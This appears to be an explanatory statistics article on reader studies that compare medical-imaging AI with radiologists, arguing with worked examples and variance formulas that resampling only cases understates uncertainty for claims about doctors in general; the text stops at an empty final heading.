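# Resampling cases but not readers: underestimated uncertainty when AI is compared with doctors on medical images

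## How an algorithm is compared with a group of readers

A reader study is an experiment in which doctors interpret medical images whose correct diagnosis the researchers already know. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) for medical imaging run such studies to find out whether an algorithm does better or worse than doctors at a task such as finding a tumour on a scan. The result is uncertain because other patients or other doctors would have given somewhat different numbers. Studies often report a margin of error that accounts for the choice of patients but not the choice of doctors. That margin is too small for a claim about doctors in general. How much too small depends mainly on how far doctors differ in skill, how many took part and how many patients the study had.

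### The usual set-up

A *reader* is a person, usually a radiologist, who interprets the images in a study. A *case* is one patient's image or examination, with a known true disease status. In a multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, several readers interpret a set of cases. Researchers also use this design to compare imaging techniques with no algorithm involved. The worked example in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) compares two kinds of MRI for detecting a tear in the wall of the aorta. Five radiologists interpreted images of 114 patients, 45 with a tear and 69 without, and rated each from 1 (definitely no tear) to 5 (definitely a tear).

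To test an algorithm, researchers have it score the same cases as the readers and compare its accuracy with the readers' average. They usually measure accuracy by the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of diseased from normal cases. In *An ensemble machine learning model based on magnetic resonance imaging features*, a study of deep endometriosis, two experienced radiologists had AUCs of 0.824 and 0.813 on the test cases, an average of 0.818. The model's AUC on the same cases was 0.938.

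The group of readers representing a profession is usually small, though two is at the low end. Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues (2014), in *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, reviewed 51 studies and found a median of six readers. In a more recent review of AI-assisted cancer imaging, *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, the number of readers per data set ranged from 2 to 18, with a median of 5.5. One exception is *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection* (2025), which compared an AI system with 68 radiologists on CT scans of 391 patients and found AUCs of 0.92 for the AI and 0.88 for the radiologists.

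### The ROC curve and the area under it

*Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that a reader calls diseased, and *specificity* is the share of normal cases that they call normal. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, for example, sensitivity was the share of confirmed cancers for which the reader recommended calling the patient back, and specificity was the share of confirmed benign lesions for which the reader did not.

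A reader can trade sensitivity for specificity. A cautious radiologist who calls back every doubtful patient will have high sensitivity and low specificity, while an equally skilled colleague who calls back only clear cases will show the reverse. Researchers therefore usually ask for a graded score as well as, or instead of, a yes or no. They can then calculate the sensitivity and specificity at every possible cut-off. The *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots the results, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and 1 − specificity (the false-alarm rate) on the horizontal. Metz explains in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* that the curve is useful because it shows all the combinations of sensitivity and specificity that a test can provide.

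In an invented study, two readers score three diseased cases (D1 to D3) and three normal ones (N1 to N3) from 1 to 5, and an algorithm scores the same cases from 0 to 1.

| Case | Reader A | Reader B | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 5 | 5 | 0.95 |
| D2 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| D3 | 2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| N1 | 3 | 4 | 0.55 |
| N2 | 2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| N3 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

If only a score of 5 counts as "diseased", reader A catches one of the three diseased cases and raises no false alarms. With a cut-off of 4, A catches two, still with no false alarms. A cut-off of 3 adds one false alarm (N1) but catches no more diseased cases. At 2, A catches all three diseased cases with two false alarms in total, and at 1 every case counts as diseased. Plotting the result for each cut-off and joining the points gives A's ROC curve.

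The *area under the ROC curve (AUC)* condenses the curve into one number, and it has a meaning that requires no geometry. It is the probability that a random diseased case has a higher score than a random normal one, with ties counting half. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* credits Hanley and McNeil, in 1982, with showing that the area is equivalent to a standard statistic based on ranks. In practice this means one can get an AUC by counting pairs:

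AUC = (pairs in the right order + half the tied pairs) ÷ (diseased cases × normal cases)

The three diseased and three normal cases form 9 pairs of one diseased and one normal case. Reader A gave D1 a 5 and D2 a 4, both higher than the scores of all three normal cases, so these two cases contribute 6 points. D3's score of 2 is lower than N1's, equal to N2's and higher than N3's, which adds 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The total is 7.5 out of 9, an AUC of 0.833. Adding up the area under the curve described above strip by strip also gives 0.833. The same count gives 7 out of 9 for reader B, or 0.778, and 8 out of 9 for the algorithm, or 0.889. The algorithm's different scale does not matter because the count uses only the order of the scores. The readers average 0.806, so the algorithm is ahead by 0.083.

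### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

A lead of 0.083 on six cases is weak evidence, because all three AUCs would have come out differently with six other patients. The *standard error* of an estimate measures this instability as the standard deviation that the estimate would have if the researchers repeated the whole study many times.

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate, usually calculated as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If the interval for the difference between an algorithm and the readers includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference. In a mammography study from Singapore, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, the AI system's AUC was 0.02 higher than that of consultant radiologists, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.05, so the study does not establish which was better.

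A method for building 95% confidence intervals should produce intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. This rate is called the method's *coverage*. If the standard error is too small, the intervals are too short and miss the true value more often. When the standard error is half the correct size, coverage is only about 67%, even if the estimate is unbiased and follows a bell curve.

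All of this rests on the idea of repeating the study. A repeated reader study would have new patients, but it could have either the same readers or new ones, and the standard error depends on that choice.

### The bootstrap, and what to redraw

Formulas exist for the standard error of a single AUC, but many researchers use the *bootstrap*, a method that replaces repetition of the study with repeated random draws from the data already in hand. *pROC*, which describes a software package for ROC analysis, sets out a version for comparing two AUCs. For the AUC of reader A the steps are these:

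1. Draw three diseased cases at random from D1, D2 and D3, with replacement, so that a case can come up twice or not at all. Do the same with the three normal cases.
2. Compute the AUC from the drawn cases, using the scores that reader A gave them.
3. Repeat this many times (*pROC* has a default of 2,000 rounds).
4. Take the standard deviation of all these AUCs. It is the bootstrap estimate of the standard error.

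Drawing the diseased and normal cases separately keeps their ratio constant. *pROC* does this by default. *Development and validation of an interpretable model integrating multimodal information*, which compares an ovarian cancer model with five readers, uses the same method with 1,000 rounds of resampling.

Suppose the first round yields D1, D3, D3 and N1, N1, N2. D1 still ranks above every N case, for 3 points. Each copy of D3 ranks below both copies of N1 and ties with N2, for half a point. The total is 4 out of 9, so reader A's AUC has dropped from 0.833 to 0.444. A second round might yield D1, D1, D2 and N2, N2, N3. A orders every one of those pairs correctly, for an AUC of 1. With so few cases, there are only 27 × 27 = 729 equally likely draws, and the standard deviation of the AUC over all of them is 0.170. The usual formula then gives an interval from 0.50 to 1.17. Since an AUC cannot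 exceed 1, this interval suggests that six cases are too few for anything but an illustration.

The researcher chooses what the computer redraws, and the choice matters. In *Evaluation of Local Tumor Outcomes Following Microwave Ablation of Colorectal Liver Metastases*, some patients had several tumours, so the researchers redrew patients rather than tumours. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* simulated repeated tests on the same subjects. The ordinary bootstrap, which ignores this grouping, worked only when differences between subjects were negligible. Two versions that accounted for the grouping had coverage close to 95% or higher.

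A researcher can resample a reader study in three ways. The first, called the *case-only bootstrap*, is to redraw the cases and keep readers A and B in every round. In the first round above, reader B's AUC is 5 out of 9, or 0.556, and the readers' average is 0.500. The second is to keep the six original cases and redraw the readers. The average is then 0.833 if A is drawn twice, 0.778 if B is drawn twice, and 0.806 if each is drawn once. The third is to redraw both. If reader A is drawn twice together with the cases of the first round, the average is 0.444 instead of 0.500. Two readers are far too few to show how readers in general vary, but the procedure is the same with ten.

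### Why the readers' AUCs rise and fall together

In the table of scores above, both readers scored all six cases. This is a *fully crossed design*, in which every reader reads every case. Dendumrongsup and colleagues counted it in 47 of their 51 studies. Its advantage is that no reader gets a better AUC merely from having an easier set of images, but it is laborious. Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, describes a less laborious alternative, the split-plot design, which divides readers and cases into groups so that each group of readers interprets only its own cases.

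Reading the same cases also makes the readers' AUCs correlated. Both readers gave D3 a low score and N1 a fairly high one, perhaps because D3 has a faint lesion and N1 a harmless shadow that resembles one. A draw with several copies of D3 and N1 therefore lowers both AUCs, as in the first round above, and a draw without them raises both to 1. Over all 729 draws, the correlation between the two readers' AUCs is 0.56. Readers' AUCs are correlated in real studies too, and the statistical model that Hillis and Schartz use has correlated errors because the readers evaluate the same cases.

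Because of this correlation, averaging over readers reduces the error less than it would if their AUCs varied independently. In the example, the standard error from redrawing cases is 0.170 for reader A and 0.216 for reader B. For their average it is 0.171, no better than for A alone. With independent AUCs, it would have been 0.137. Adding more readers would not help much, since they would all read the same cases, including D3 and N1.

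In the endometriosis study, the interval for the first radiologist's AUC ran from 0.741 to 0.907, a width of 0.166. Even if the second radiologist's AUC had no error, the average of the two would have half the first one's error, so its interval would be about 0.083 wide. The published interval for the average, 0.79 to 0.84, is 0.05 wide, which looks too narrow even if it is meant to describe only those two radiologists.

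Readers also differ from one another on identical images. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, the AUCs of five readers working without AI ranged from 0.791 to 0.896. Some of that spread is chance, because each reader's judgement varies from case to case, but some presumably reflects differences in skill. With five different readers, the average of 0.85 could easily have been 0.01 or 0.02 higher or lower.

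Using the case-only bootstrap amounts to assuming that the researchers could have recruited no other readers. The same five people appear in every round, whether there are a thousand rounds or a million, so the spread of the results reflects only chance in which cases were drawn. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a review by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, an analysis has to account for the variability of both patients and readers if its conclusions are to extend to both. The case-only bootstrap does not meet this requirement because it leaves out the variability of readers.

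## Whether the conclusion is about these readers or readers in general

Leaving out the variability of readers is a mistake only when the conclusion extends beyond the readers who took part. Readers are *fixed* if the conclusion is about them alone, and *random* if they represent a larger population that the conclusion is meant to cover. The same distinction applies to cases. "Random" here describes what the researchers want to conclude, so readers can be random even if they were not selected at random.

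### Four analyses of one study

In a hypothetical study, nine radiologists and an algorithm read the same 200 chest X-rays. The algorithm's AUC is 0.89 and the radiologists average 0.85, so the algorithm leads by 0.04. All four possible analyses give this same lead, but they give different margins of error and support different conclusions.

| Readers | Cases | What a bootstrap would redraw | Sentence that the interval supports (each with its own margin) |
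|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Random | Cases | "Across patients like these, the algorithm beats the average of these nine radiologists by 0.04." |
| Random | Random | Readers and cases | "Across patients like these, the algorithm beats the average of radiologists like these nine by 0.04." |
| Random | Fixed | Readers | "On these 200 X-rays, the algorithm beats the average of radiologists like these nine by 0.04." |
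| Fixed | Fixed | Nothing | "On these 200 X-rays, the algorithm beats the average of these nine radiologists by 0.04." |

Hillis and Schartz say that researchers typically want to generalize to both readers and cases, but that fixed cases can be useful when the question is about the readers themselves, such as whether residents do worse than radiologists. A simple t-test on the readers' AUCs also treats the cases as fixed, and *Standalone CAD* describes an earlier comparison of an algorithm with radiologists that allowed only for reader variability. If both readers and cases are fixed, almost the only uncertainty left is that a radiologist might score the same image differently on another day. To measure that properly, researchers would need every reader to read the images twice.

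A broader claim needs more data. Hillis and Schartz calculated how many cases a study like the one on aortic tears would need for an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC difference of 0.05 between the two kinds of MRI. With five readers, it would need 126 cases if the readers are fixed, 166 if the cases are fixed and 213 if both are random. For a conclusion about readers and patients in general, 2,000 cases would not be enough with three readers, but 134 would be enough with eight. Researchers who have many images but few willing radiologists therefore have a practical reason to treat the readers as fixed.

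### Why a claim about radiologists needs random readers

The argument against pairing fixed readers with a general claim is short:

1. The paper draws a conclusion about radiologists, or about some other class of doctors.
2. The doctors who took part are a sample from that class.
3. A different sample would have had a different average AUC, even on the same images.
4. So a 95% interval for the paper's conclusion has to allow for the choice of doctors.

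Authors can limit their conclusion to the doctors they tested, but they rarely have much reason to, since a finding about nine anonymous people is of little use to anyone else. If they would have written the same conclusion with a colleague in place of one of the nine, they regard their readers as a sample of interchangeable members of a larger group.

How much doctors differ has to be measured, and the spread among the five readers in the stroke study is only one example. If radiologists hardly differed on some task, ignoring differences between readers would do little harm there, so the argument is stronger for some studies than for others. In a study of an AI aid, where each reader works with and without it, differences in skill largely cancel out, and the variation that matters is in how much each reader benefits.

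The case-only bootstrap is suitable when the target is the average of the nine radiologists' true AUCs, meaning the AUCs they would have over an unlimited number of patients. A repeat of the study would then involve the same nine people and 200 new patients, and the case-only bootstrap imitates this. It also allows for a radiologist's inconsistency from image to image, because each redrawn case keeps the score the radiologist gave it. If the cases are independent and reasonably numerous, about 95% of the intervals should contain the nine-reader average, and the same would hold for a single reader's AUC.

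The error is to use the same interval for a claim about radiologists in general. That claim is about the average true AUC of the whole profession, and the interval doesn't account for how far the nine radiologists' average may be from it. With a million X-rays instead of 200, the case-only interval would shrink almost to a point. That is reasonable for the nine, since a million images would be enough to measure their average almost exactly. But testing nine radiologists can't establish the profession's average to three decimal places, however many images they read.

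The two claims are easily confused, as *MSK-LLaVA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study tested whether AI-written reports and heat maps help doctors find fractures on X-rays. Three physicians who were not radiologists, each with less than a year of emergency department experience, read 116 examinations with and without the AI. Their accuracy rose from 88.2% to 94.3% with it, a gain of 6.0 percentage points with an interval from 1.1 to 10.9. That interval reflects only variation between examinations. According to the supplement, the bootstrap check also kept all three readers, and the inference was "conditional on the participating readers". The abstract, however, concludes that AI assistance "may improve fracture detection among nonradiologist physicians".

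The three physicians gained 4.3, 7.8 and 6.0 points, which is encouraging, but many other physicians could still gain much less. Lee and colleagues do list the number of readers as a limitation, and they word their claim cautiously with "may". Still, someone who reads only the abstract sees a general claim with statistics about three people. Hillis and Schartz ask authors to state which populations their conclusions apply to and why, and complain that this information is too often missing. One sentence is enough, such as the one in the methods section of *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* stating that the analysis treats both readers and cases as random.

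Psycholinguists, who run experiments on how people process language, had the same argument half a century ago. A typical experiment might time 30 people as they recognize 20 nouns and 20 verbs. Researchers would allow for the choice of people but treat the words as fixed, then draw conclusions about nouns and verbs in general. Herbert Clark's *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973) objected that words vary, as people do, so a different set of words might have given a different result. In simulations by Forster and Dickinson, reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, tests that allowed for only the people or only the words produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases. According to Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), Clark's critique profoundly affected how researchers analysed such experiments over the following two decades. In a reader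 study that resamples only the images, the readers are neglected as the words were in those experiments.

### Objections

Readers are almost never a random sample. They are volunteers, often colleagues of the researchers. A random-reader analysis can still give an interval of suitable width for a claim about the kind of radiologist who volunteers, but it can't correct for how volunteers differ from the rest of the profession. Suppose that radiologists who volunteer for studies have an average AUC of 0.85 and the whole profession 0.83. As more volunteers take part, their average will settle near 0.85, and no variance formula will move the centre of the interval to 0.83. That bias needs a separate remedy and is not a reason to ignore the uncertainty from sampling readers. The images in a hospital's archive are not a random sample of patients either, yet hardly anyone drops the margin of error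 for cases on that account.

Only better recruitment can repair this selection bias. The readers should be typical of those who would interpret the test in practice, which *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* counts among the uncontroversial features of good design. In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance for makers of software that marks possible abnormalities on images, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends confidence intervals that account for reader and case variability. It separately warns that a few readers with similar training, such as readers all from one clinic, may not represent the software's future users. Such a group can distort the interval's width as well as its centre. Colleagues who trained together probably resemble one another more than they resemble radiologists elsewhere, so the variance between them will tend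 to be too low. For a convenience sample, the random-reader interval is therefore best regarded as a minimum, and dropping the reader term makes it even shorter.

A more technical worry is that a handful of readers is too few to estimate a variance precisely. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* gives the usual number of readers as 4 to 10, and at the lower end of that range the worry is justified. If true AUCs follow a bell curve across readers and the study measured each one without error, a 95% interval for their standard deviation would run from 0.68 to 1.9 times the observed value with nine readers, from 0.60 to 2.9 times with five, and from 0.52 to 6.3 times with three. An observed standard deviation of 0.03 among three readers would thus be compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.016 to 0.19.

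Some researchers treat a small group of readers as fixed. *Evaluation of deep‐learning image reconstruction for chest CT examinations* used a fixed-reader analysis because only five observers rated image quality. It also reported an analysis that treated the observers as random, which gave wider intervals. At the lower of two radiation doses, the new methods kept all their significant advantages over the standard one, but at the full dose one of them no longer had a significant advantage on two of the quality questions. Hillis and Schartz similarly recommend a fixed-reader analysis for fewer than four readers, and at least four readers, preferably more, for a conclusion about readers in general.

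This is good advice as long as the conclusion is narrowed too. Having fewer readers means knowing less about readers in general, yet switching from random to fixed readers normally makes the interval narrower. A study that went from five readers to three, switched to a fixed-reader analysis and kept its claim about radiologists would therefore appear more precise, despite having less evidence for that claim. Leaving out the reader term assumes that the reader variance is zero, which is usually a worse estimate than a rough one from five readers. Methods for random readers allow for the roughness by multiplying the standard error by more than 1.96. If all the uncertainty came from the readers, the multiplier would be 2.3 for nine readers, 2.8 for five and 4.3 for three. With three readers the interval may be too wide to be useful, in which case the study supports a conclusion about those three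 people and not much more.

If a hospital cares only about its own nine radiologists and tests all of them, it can treat them as fixed. There is no larger group to generalize to, so the case-only interval is appropriate until the staff changes. But most hospitals that consult a published study employ different radiologists from those in it. A conclusion about their own staff is more uncertain than one about the profession, because their radiologists may also differ from the average. For a hospital with five radiologists and a study with nine, the reader variance is multiplied by 1/9 + 1/5 instead of 1/9, which makes the readers' part of the standard error about 1.7 times as large.

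### Groups of mixed experience

The phrase "radiologists like these nine" is clear enough if the nine are alike. But suppose six are specialists with an average AUC of 0.88 and three are residents, doctors still in training, with an average of 0.79. The overall average is still 0.85, as before, but the algorithm's lead of 0.04 now combines a lead of 0.01 over the specialists with a lead of 0.10 over the residents. With three specialists and six residents, the overall average would have been 0.82 and the lead 0.07, even if each group read equally well in both cases. A pooled average describes a population with the same mix of readers as the study, here two specialists for every resident, and that mix may not match any real hospital's.

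Treating the readers as random does not solve this, and it can add another problem. A standard random-reader analysis assumes that all nine come from one population, so another study might by chance have had five residents or none. Even if the readers within each group were equally good, the gap between the groups would produce a standard error of 0.015 for the average. That is appropriate if the researchers took whoever replied to an email. If they decided in advance on six specialists and three residents, the mix could not have varied, and they should resample each group separately, as they would diseased and normal cases.

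The Singapore mammography study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, had 17 readers: four consultants, four senior radiologists and nine residents. The researchers chose more residents because they expected residents to vary more. That is a sensible way to estimate variability in each group, but an average over all 17 would describe a department in which more than half the readers are residents. If an algorithm is meant to do a consultant's job, the relevant result is the separate comparison with consultants.

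A non-significant difference between groups does not justify pooling them either. In *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*, six readers with 6 to 14 years of experience had an average AUC of 0.73, and seven with 3 to 4 years had an average of 0.672. The p-value was 0.173, but with so few readers the data are compatible with no gap or with one of more than 0.1. It is safer to report each group separately, even though each is then small. The Singapore comparison with consultants, for instance, includes four consultants, the fewest that Hillis and Schartz recommend for a conclusion about readers in general.

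## What resampling only the cases leaves out

If the readers do belong to one population, a short calculation shows how much too narrow a case-only interval is. It requires the number of readers and three other quantities: how much true AUCs differ between readers, how much one reader's AUC varies with the choice of cases, and how much two readers' AUCs vary together.

### The variance of the readers' average

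Suppose J readers take part. The AUC that reader j gets in the study has three parts:

AUC_j = μ + R_j + e_j

Here μ is the average true AUC of the whole population of readers, so a claim about radiologists in general is a claim about μ. R_j is reader j's own true AUC minus μ. If the population averages 0.85 and a reader's true AUC is 0.88, R_j is 0.03. e_j is the error from reading this particular sample of cases, plus some inconsistency on the reader's part. This is a version, for a single imaging technique, of the model that Obuchowski and Rockette proposed in 1995 and that Hillis and Schartz use.

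The variance of R_j is the *reader variance*, σ²_R. The variance of e_j is Var, and the covariance between the errors of two readers is Cov2, which is normally positive because both read the same cases. (The 2 is only a label. Studies of two imaging techniques also have a Cov1 and a Cov3.)

Averaging over the J readers gives μ, plus the average of the R_j, plus the average of the e_j. If the readers are independent draws from the population, the average of the R_j has variance σ²_R/J. The errors are not independent, so their sum has J variances and J(J − 1) covariances in it. Dividing by J² gives [Var + (J − 1)Cov2]/J. Altogether:

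variance of the readers' average = σ²_R/J + [Var + (J − 1)Cov2]/J

The piece with σ²_R is the reader term and the rest is the case term. A case-only bootstrap keeps the same R_j in every round. These shift all the bootstrap averages by the same amount, and a constant shift has no effect on a standard deviation. The case-only bootstrap therefore estimates the case term and omits the reader term entirely. The true standard error is larger than the case-only one by the factor

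√(1 + σ²_R / (Var + (J − 1)Cov2))

An algorithm has no reader effect R_j, so when a study compares an algorithm with the readers' average, a case-only analysis omits the same variance term, σ²_R/J.

Adding readers brings the factor closer to 1, but only because the case term levels off at Cov2 while the reader term shrinks towards zero as J grows. Gallas gives an example from a mammography study with 20 readers. If all 20 had read the same 30 cancers, the standard error of the AUC would have been 0.041. With the readers in four groups, each with its own 20 cancers, it was 0.023, from fewer than half as many readings. The 0.041 would have come mainly from the cases, since leaving out a reader standard deviation of 0.03 would lower it by only about 1%.

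The conclusion holds even if Var differs between readers. In general, the variance of a study's result is the sum of two terms. The first is the variance of the panel's average true AUC across possible panels of readers. The second is the case-sampling variance for a given panel, averaged over panels. A case-only bootstrap estimates only the case-sampling variance, and only for the panel that took part.

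### Seven sources of variation

The case-only bootstrap still captures the variation specific to how each reader handles particular cases. Breaking down Var and Cov2, which each combine several sources of variation, shows this.

The average AUC of J readers is the mean of the points they earn for their diseased–normal pairs. In the invented table of six cases, readers A and B earn a total of 14.5 points for nine pairs each, so their average AUC is 14.5/18 = 0.806.

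The variance of a mean is the average covariance over all pairs of its entries (including each entry with itself). Two entries here can have in common a reader, a normal case, a diseased case or any combination of these. If they have nothing in common, they are independent and contribute nothing. That leaves seven combinations, and hence seven terms. With N0 normal and N1 diseased cases, the formula that Gallas gives is

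variance = σ²_0/N0 + σ²_1/N1 + σ²_01/(N0·N1) + σ²_R/J + σ²_0R/(N0·J) + σ²_1R/(N1·J) + σ²_01R/(N0·N1·J)

| Term | What varies | In the case-only standard error? |
|---|---|---|
| σ²_0/N0 | How hard the normal cases are for everyone | Yes |
| σ²_1/N1 | How hard the diseased cases are for everyone | Yes |
| σ²_01/(N0·N1) | How hard particular diseased–normal pairs are for everyone | Yes |
| σ²_R/J | How skilled the readers are | No |
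| σ²_0R/(N0·J) | Which normal cases mislead which readers | Yes |
| σ²_1R/(N1·J) | Which diseased cases escape which readers | Yes |
| σ²_01R/(N0·N1·J) | Whatever is specific to one reader and one pair, including inconsistency | Yes |

Suppose reader A compares D1 with N1, and also D2 with N2. These two comparisons share a reader but no case. If each study used a new reader A, the two comparisons would tend to succeed or fail together across studies, because a good reader is more likely to get both right. Their covariance would be exactly σ²_R. If A is the same person in every study, A's skill is a constant, so the two outcomes are independent and their covariance is zero. But A's comparisons of D3 with N1 and of D3 with N2 are correlated even when A is fixed, because D3 may or may not be the kind of lesion that A tends to miss. Resampling the cases captures this correlation, so it still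 includes the reader-by-case terms, even though they have an R in their names.

The three terms without an R add up to Cov2, and the three reader-by-case terms add up to (Var − Cov2)/J. Their sum, Cov2 + (Var − Cov2)/J, is a rearrangement of the case term in the shorter formula.

Software output may give these components in either of two versions. DIDSR's *Components of Variance*, a help page from the FDA division where Gallas works, attributes the "pure variance" version to Barrett, Clarkson and Kupinski, while Gallas's method starts from the conditional covariances. The conditional covariances overlap. For example, the covariance of two comparisons that share both reader A and case D3 includes σ²_R because they share A. Arithmetic converts one version into the other, but deleting a single line leaves the fixed-reader variance only in the pure version.

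Barrett, Kupinski and Clarkson, who helped develop this theory, saw no apparent advantage in computing the variance term by term. In *Probabilistic foundations of the MRMC method* (2005), they derived a variance with three terms from three sources of randomness (the images, the readers' skill and each reader's own uncertainty). They could produce the usual kind of expansion only by adding and subtracting averages. They may well be right about computing the total, but the terms are still useful for finding out what a particular shortcut omits.

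Every term except σ²_R/J has a number of cases in its denominator, so if the ratio of diseased to normal cases stays the same, Var and Cov2 fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of cases. The terms with N0·N1 fall faster, but they are normally small. Hillis and Schartz also assume this scaling in their sample-size program, with σ²_R constant, and cite simulations in which the assumption held approximately.

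### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The readers' true AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.03, so σ²_R = 0.0009. In a study of 200 cases, Var = 0.0012 and Cov2 = 0.0006.

These values are plausible. A standard approximation that Hillis and Schartz quote gives a Var of about 0.0012 for an AUC of 0.80 with 100 diseased and 100 normal cases. The invented errors have a correlation of 0.5 between readers, compared with 0.43 in the study of aortic tears.

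With five readers, the case term is (0.0012 + 4 × 0.0006)/5 = 0.00072. Its square root, 0.027, is the case-only standard error. The reader term is 0.0009/5 = 0.00018. The two terms add up to 0.0009, so the true standard error is 0.030. The case-only interval is about 11% too short, which few people would worry about.

With 2,000 cases, the case term is a tenth as large, or 0.000072, but the reader term is still 0.00018. The case-only standard error is 0.0085, and the true one is 0.016.

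| Readers | Cases | Case-only standard error | True standard error | Coverage of the case-only 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 92% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.0085 | 0.016 | 71% |
| 5 | 20,000 | 0.0027 | 0.014 | 30% |
| 20 | 200 | 0.025 | 0.026 | 94% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.0079 | 0.010 | 87% |
| 20 | 20,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0072 | 51% |

The coverage figures depend on the assumptions that Var and Cov2 are inversely proportional to the number of cases, that the readers' average is unbiased and normally distributed, and that the bootstrap estimates the case term exactly. Coverage is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within ±1.96 × (case-only standard error ÷ true standard error). For five readers and 2,000 cases, this range is ±1.96 × 0.535 = ±1.05.

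The omission therefore gets relatively worse as cases are added, even though the estimate itself improves. Going from 2,000 to 20,000 cases reduces the true standard error by only 14%, but it reduces the case-only standard error by 68%. If the five readers averaged 0.85 on 20,000 cases, the case-only interval would run from 0.845 to 0.855, while an interval based on the true standard error would run from 0.823 to 0.877. The wider interval assumes that σ²_R is known. If it had to be estimated from five readers, the interval would be wider still.

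With five readers, the reader term becomes larger than the case term at 800 cases, where coverage is about 83%. With 20 readers, it becomes larger at 2,800 cases.

The true standard error also can't fall below σ_R/√J, however many cases the readers interpret. In this example, that limit is 0.013 for five readers and 0.0067 for twenty. A research team that wanted a standard error of 0.01 would need at least ten readers.

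Resampling only the cases can also mislead a team planning a study. Suppose the budget covers 10,000 readings. The case-only standard error would be 0.006 for two readers with 5,000 cases each and 0.0115 for ten readers with 1,000 cases each, so a team relying on it would choose two readers. But the true standard errors are 0.022 for two readers and 0.015 for ten. In this set-up, relying on the case-only standard error always leads to fewer readers and more cases, because the calculation counts each added image as new evidence but each added reader only as another look at the same images.

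### Is a reader standard deviation of 0.03 realistic?

The example depends heavily on σ_R, and the spread of reported AUCs is a poor guide to it because each reported AUC contains the reader's e_j as well as R_j. Hillis, Al Mohammad and Brennan (2019), in *Estimating latent reader-performance variability using the Obuchowski-Rockette method*, separated the two for 29 radiologists in Jordan who each read 60 chest CT scans. The middle 95% of the observed AUCs spanned 0.18, but they estimated that the middle 95% of the true AUCs spanned only 0.07.

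On a bell curve, a span of 0.07 corresponds to a σ_R of about 0.018. With that value in place of 0.03, coverage for five readers would be 94% at 200 cases, 85% at 2,000 and 47% at 20,000, which is a milder version of the same pattern. Taking the observed span at face value would have put σ_R at 0.046 and greatly exaggerated the problem, because with only sixty cases, much of the apparent difference between those radiologists was noise. In some mammography data the reader term is almost negligible, so a case-only interval is not necessarily badly wrong.

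The study of aortic tears gives an example with real estimates throughout. Its reader term comes from differences in how much each reader gains from one kind of MRI over the other. Hillis and Schartz work through a planned study with seven readers and 148 cases. From their figures, the standard error of the AUC difference is 0.0155 with fixed readers and 0.0172 with random readers, or 1.11 times as large. The power to detect a true difference of 0.05 falls from 90% with fixed readers to 80% with random readers.

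With ten times as many cases, the same estimates imply a factor of 1.84, and a fixed-reader interval would have about 71% coverage for readers in general. This is close to the result for 2,000 cases in the invented example, though the match is partly luck.

The floor also explains why 2,000 cases were not enough for three readers in their calculations. On these estimates, no number of cases would be enough, because the power for three readers levels off at about 62% as cases increase. The uncertainty about readers remains, and it has to be estimated from only three people.

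### The DeLong test

Many papers use a formula instead of a bootstrap, most often the method of DeLong and colleagues. This method gives the standard error of an AUC and can test the difference between two AUCs from the same cases. It estimates the same uncertainty as the case-only bootstrap, though papers often cite it as if that were sufficient.

For reader A in the six-case table, it goes as follows. For each diseased case, take the share of normal cases that A scored lower, counting ties as half. That is 1 for D1, 1 for D2 and 0.5 for D3. For each normal case, take the share of diseased cases that A scored higher, which is 0.667 for N1, 0.833 for N2 and 1 for N3. The sample variance of the diseased shares is 0.083 and that of the normal shares 0.028. Divide each by its number of cases, three in both instances, and add them:

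0.083/3 + 0.028/3 = 0.037

The square root is 0.192. The bootstrap gave 0.170, but the two need not agree closely with so few cases. This calculation uses only differences between cases. Averaging the shares of readers A and B first gives 0.196, but the calculation still doesn't compare the two readers.

*Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, a paper on simulating reader studies, describes the DeLong, jackknife and bootstrap estimates of these variances as "conditional-on-readers" and treats them as inputs to the Obuchowski–Rockette model. In that model they supply Var and Cov2, and the reader term comes from the spread of the readers' AUCs. So a paper's use of DeLong is not in itself a sign of a mistake; that depends on whether the analysis also accounts for variation among readers.

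Testing the algorithm against only one radiologist doesn't avoid the problem of reader variation. In the invented example with 200 cases, the DeLong standard error for a single reader would be √0.0012 = 0.035, which is larger than the 0.027 for five readers but still too small. As an estimate of the average radiologist's AUC, one reader's AUC has a standard error of √(0.0009 + 0.0012) = 0.046, so the DeLong interval would have about 86% coverage. With 2,000 cases, coverage would fall to 50%.

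Repeating the test for each reader doesn't help much either. If an algorithm beats five radiologists in five separate DeLong tests, the results apply only to those five. The differences between the results contain information about σ²_R, but each p-value is calculated without it.

### Pooling the readings

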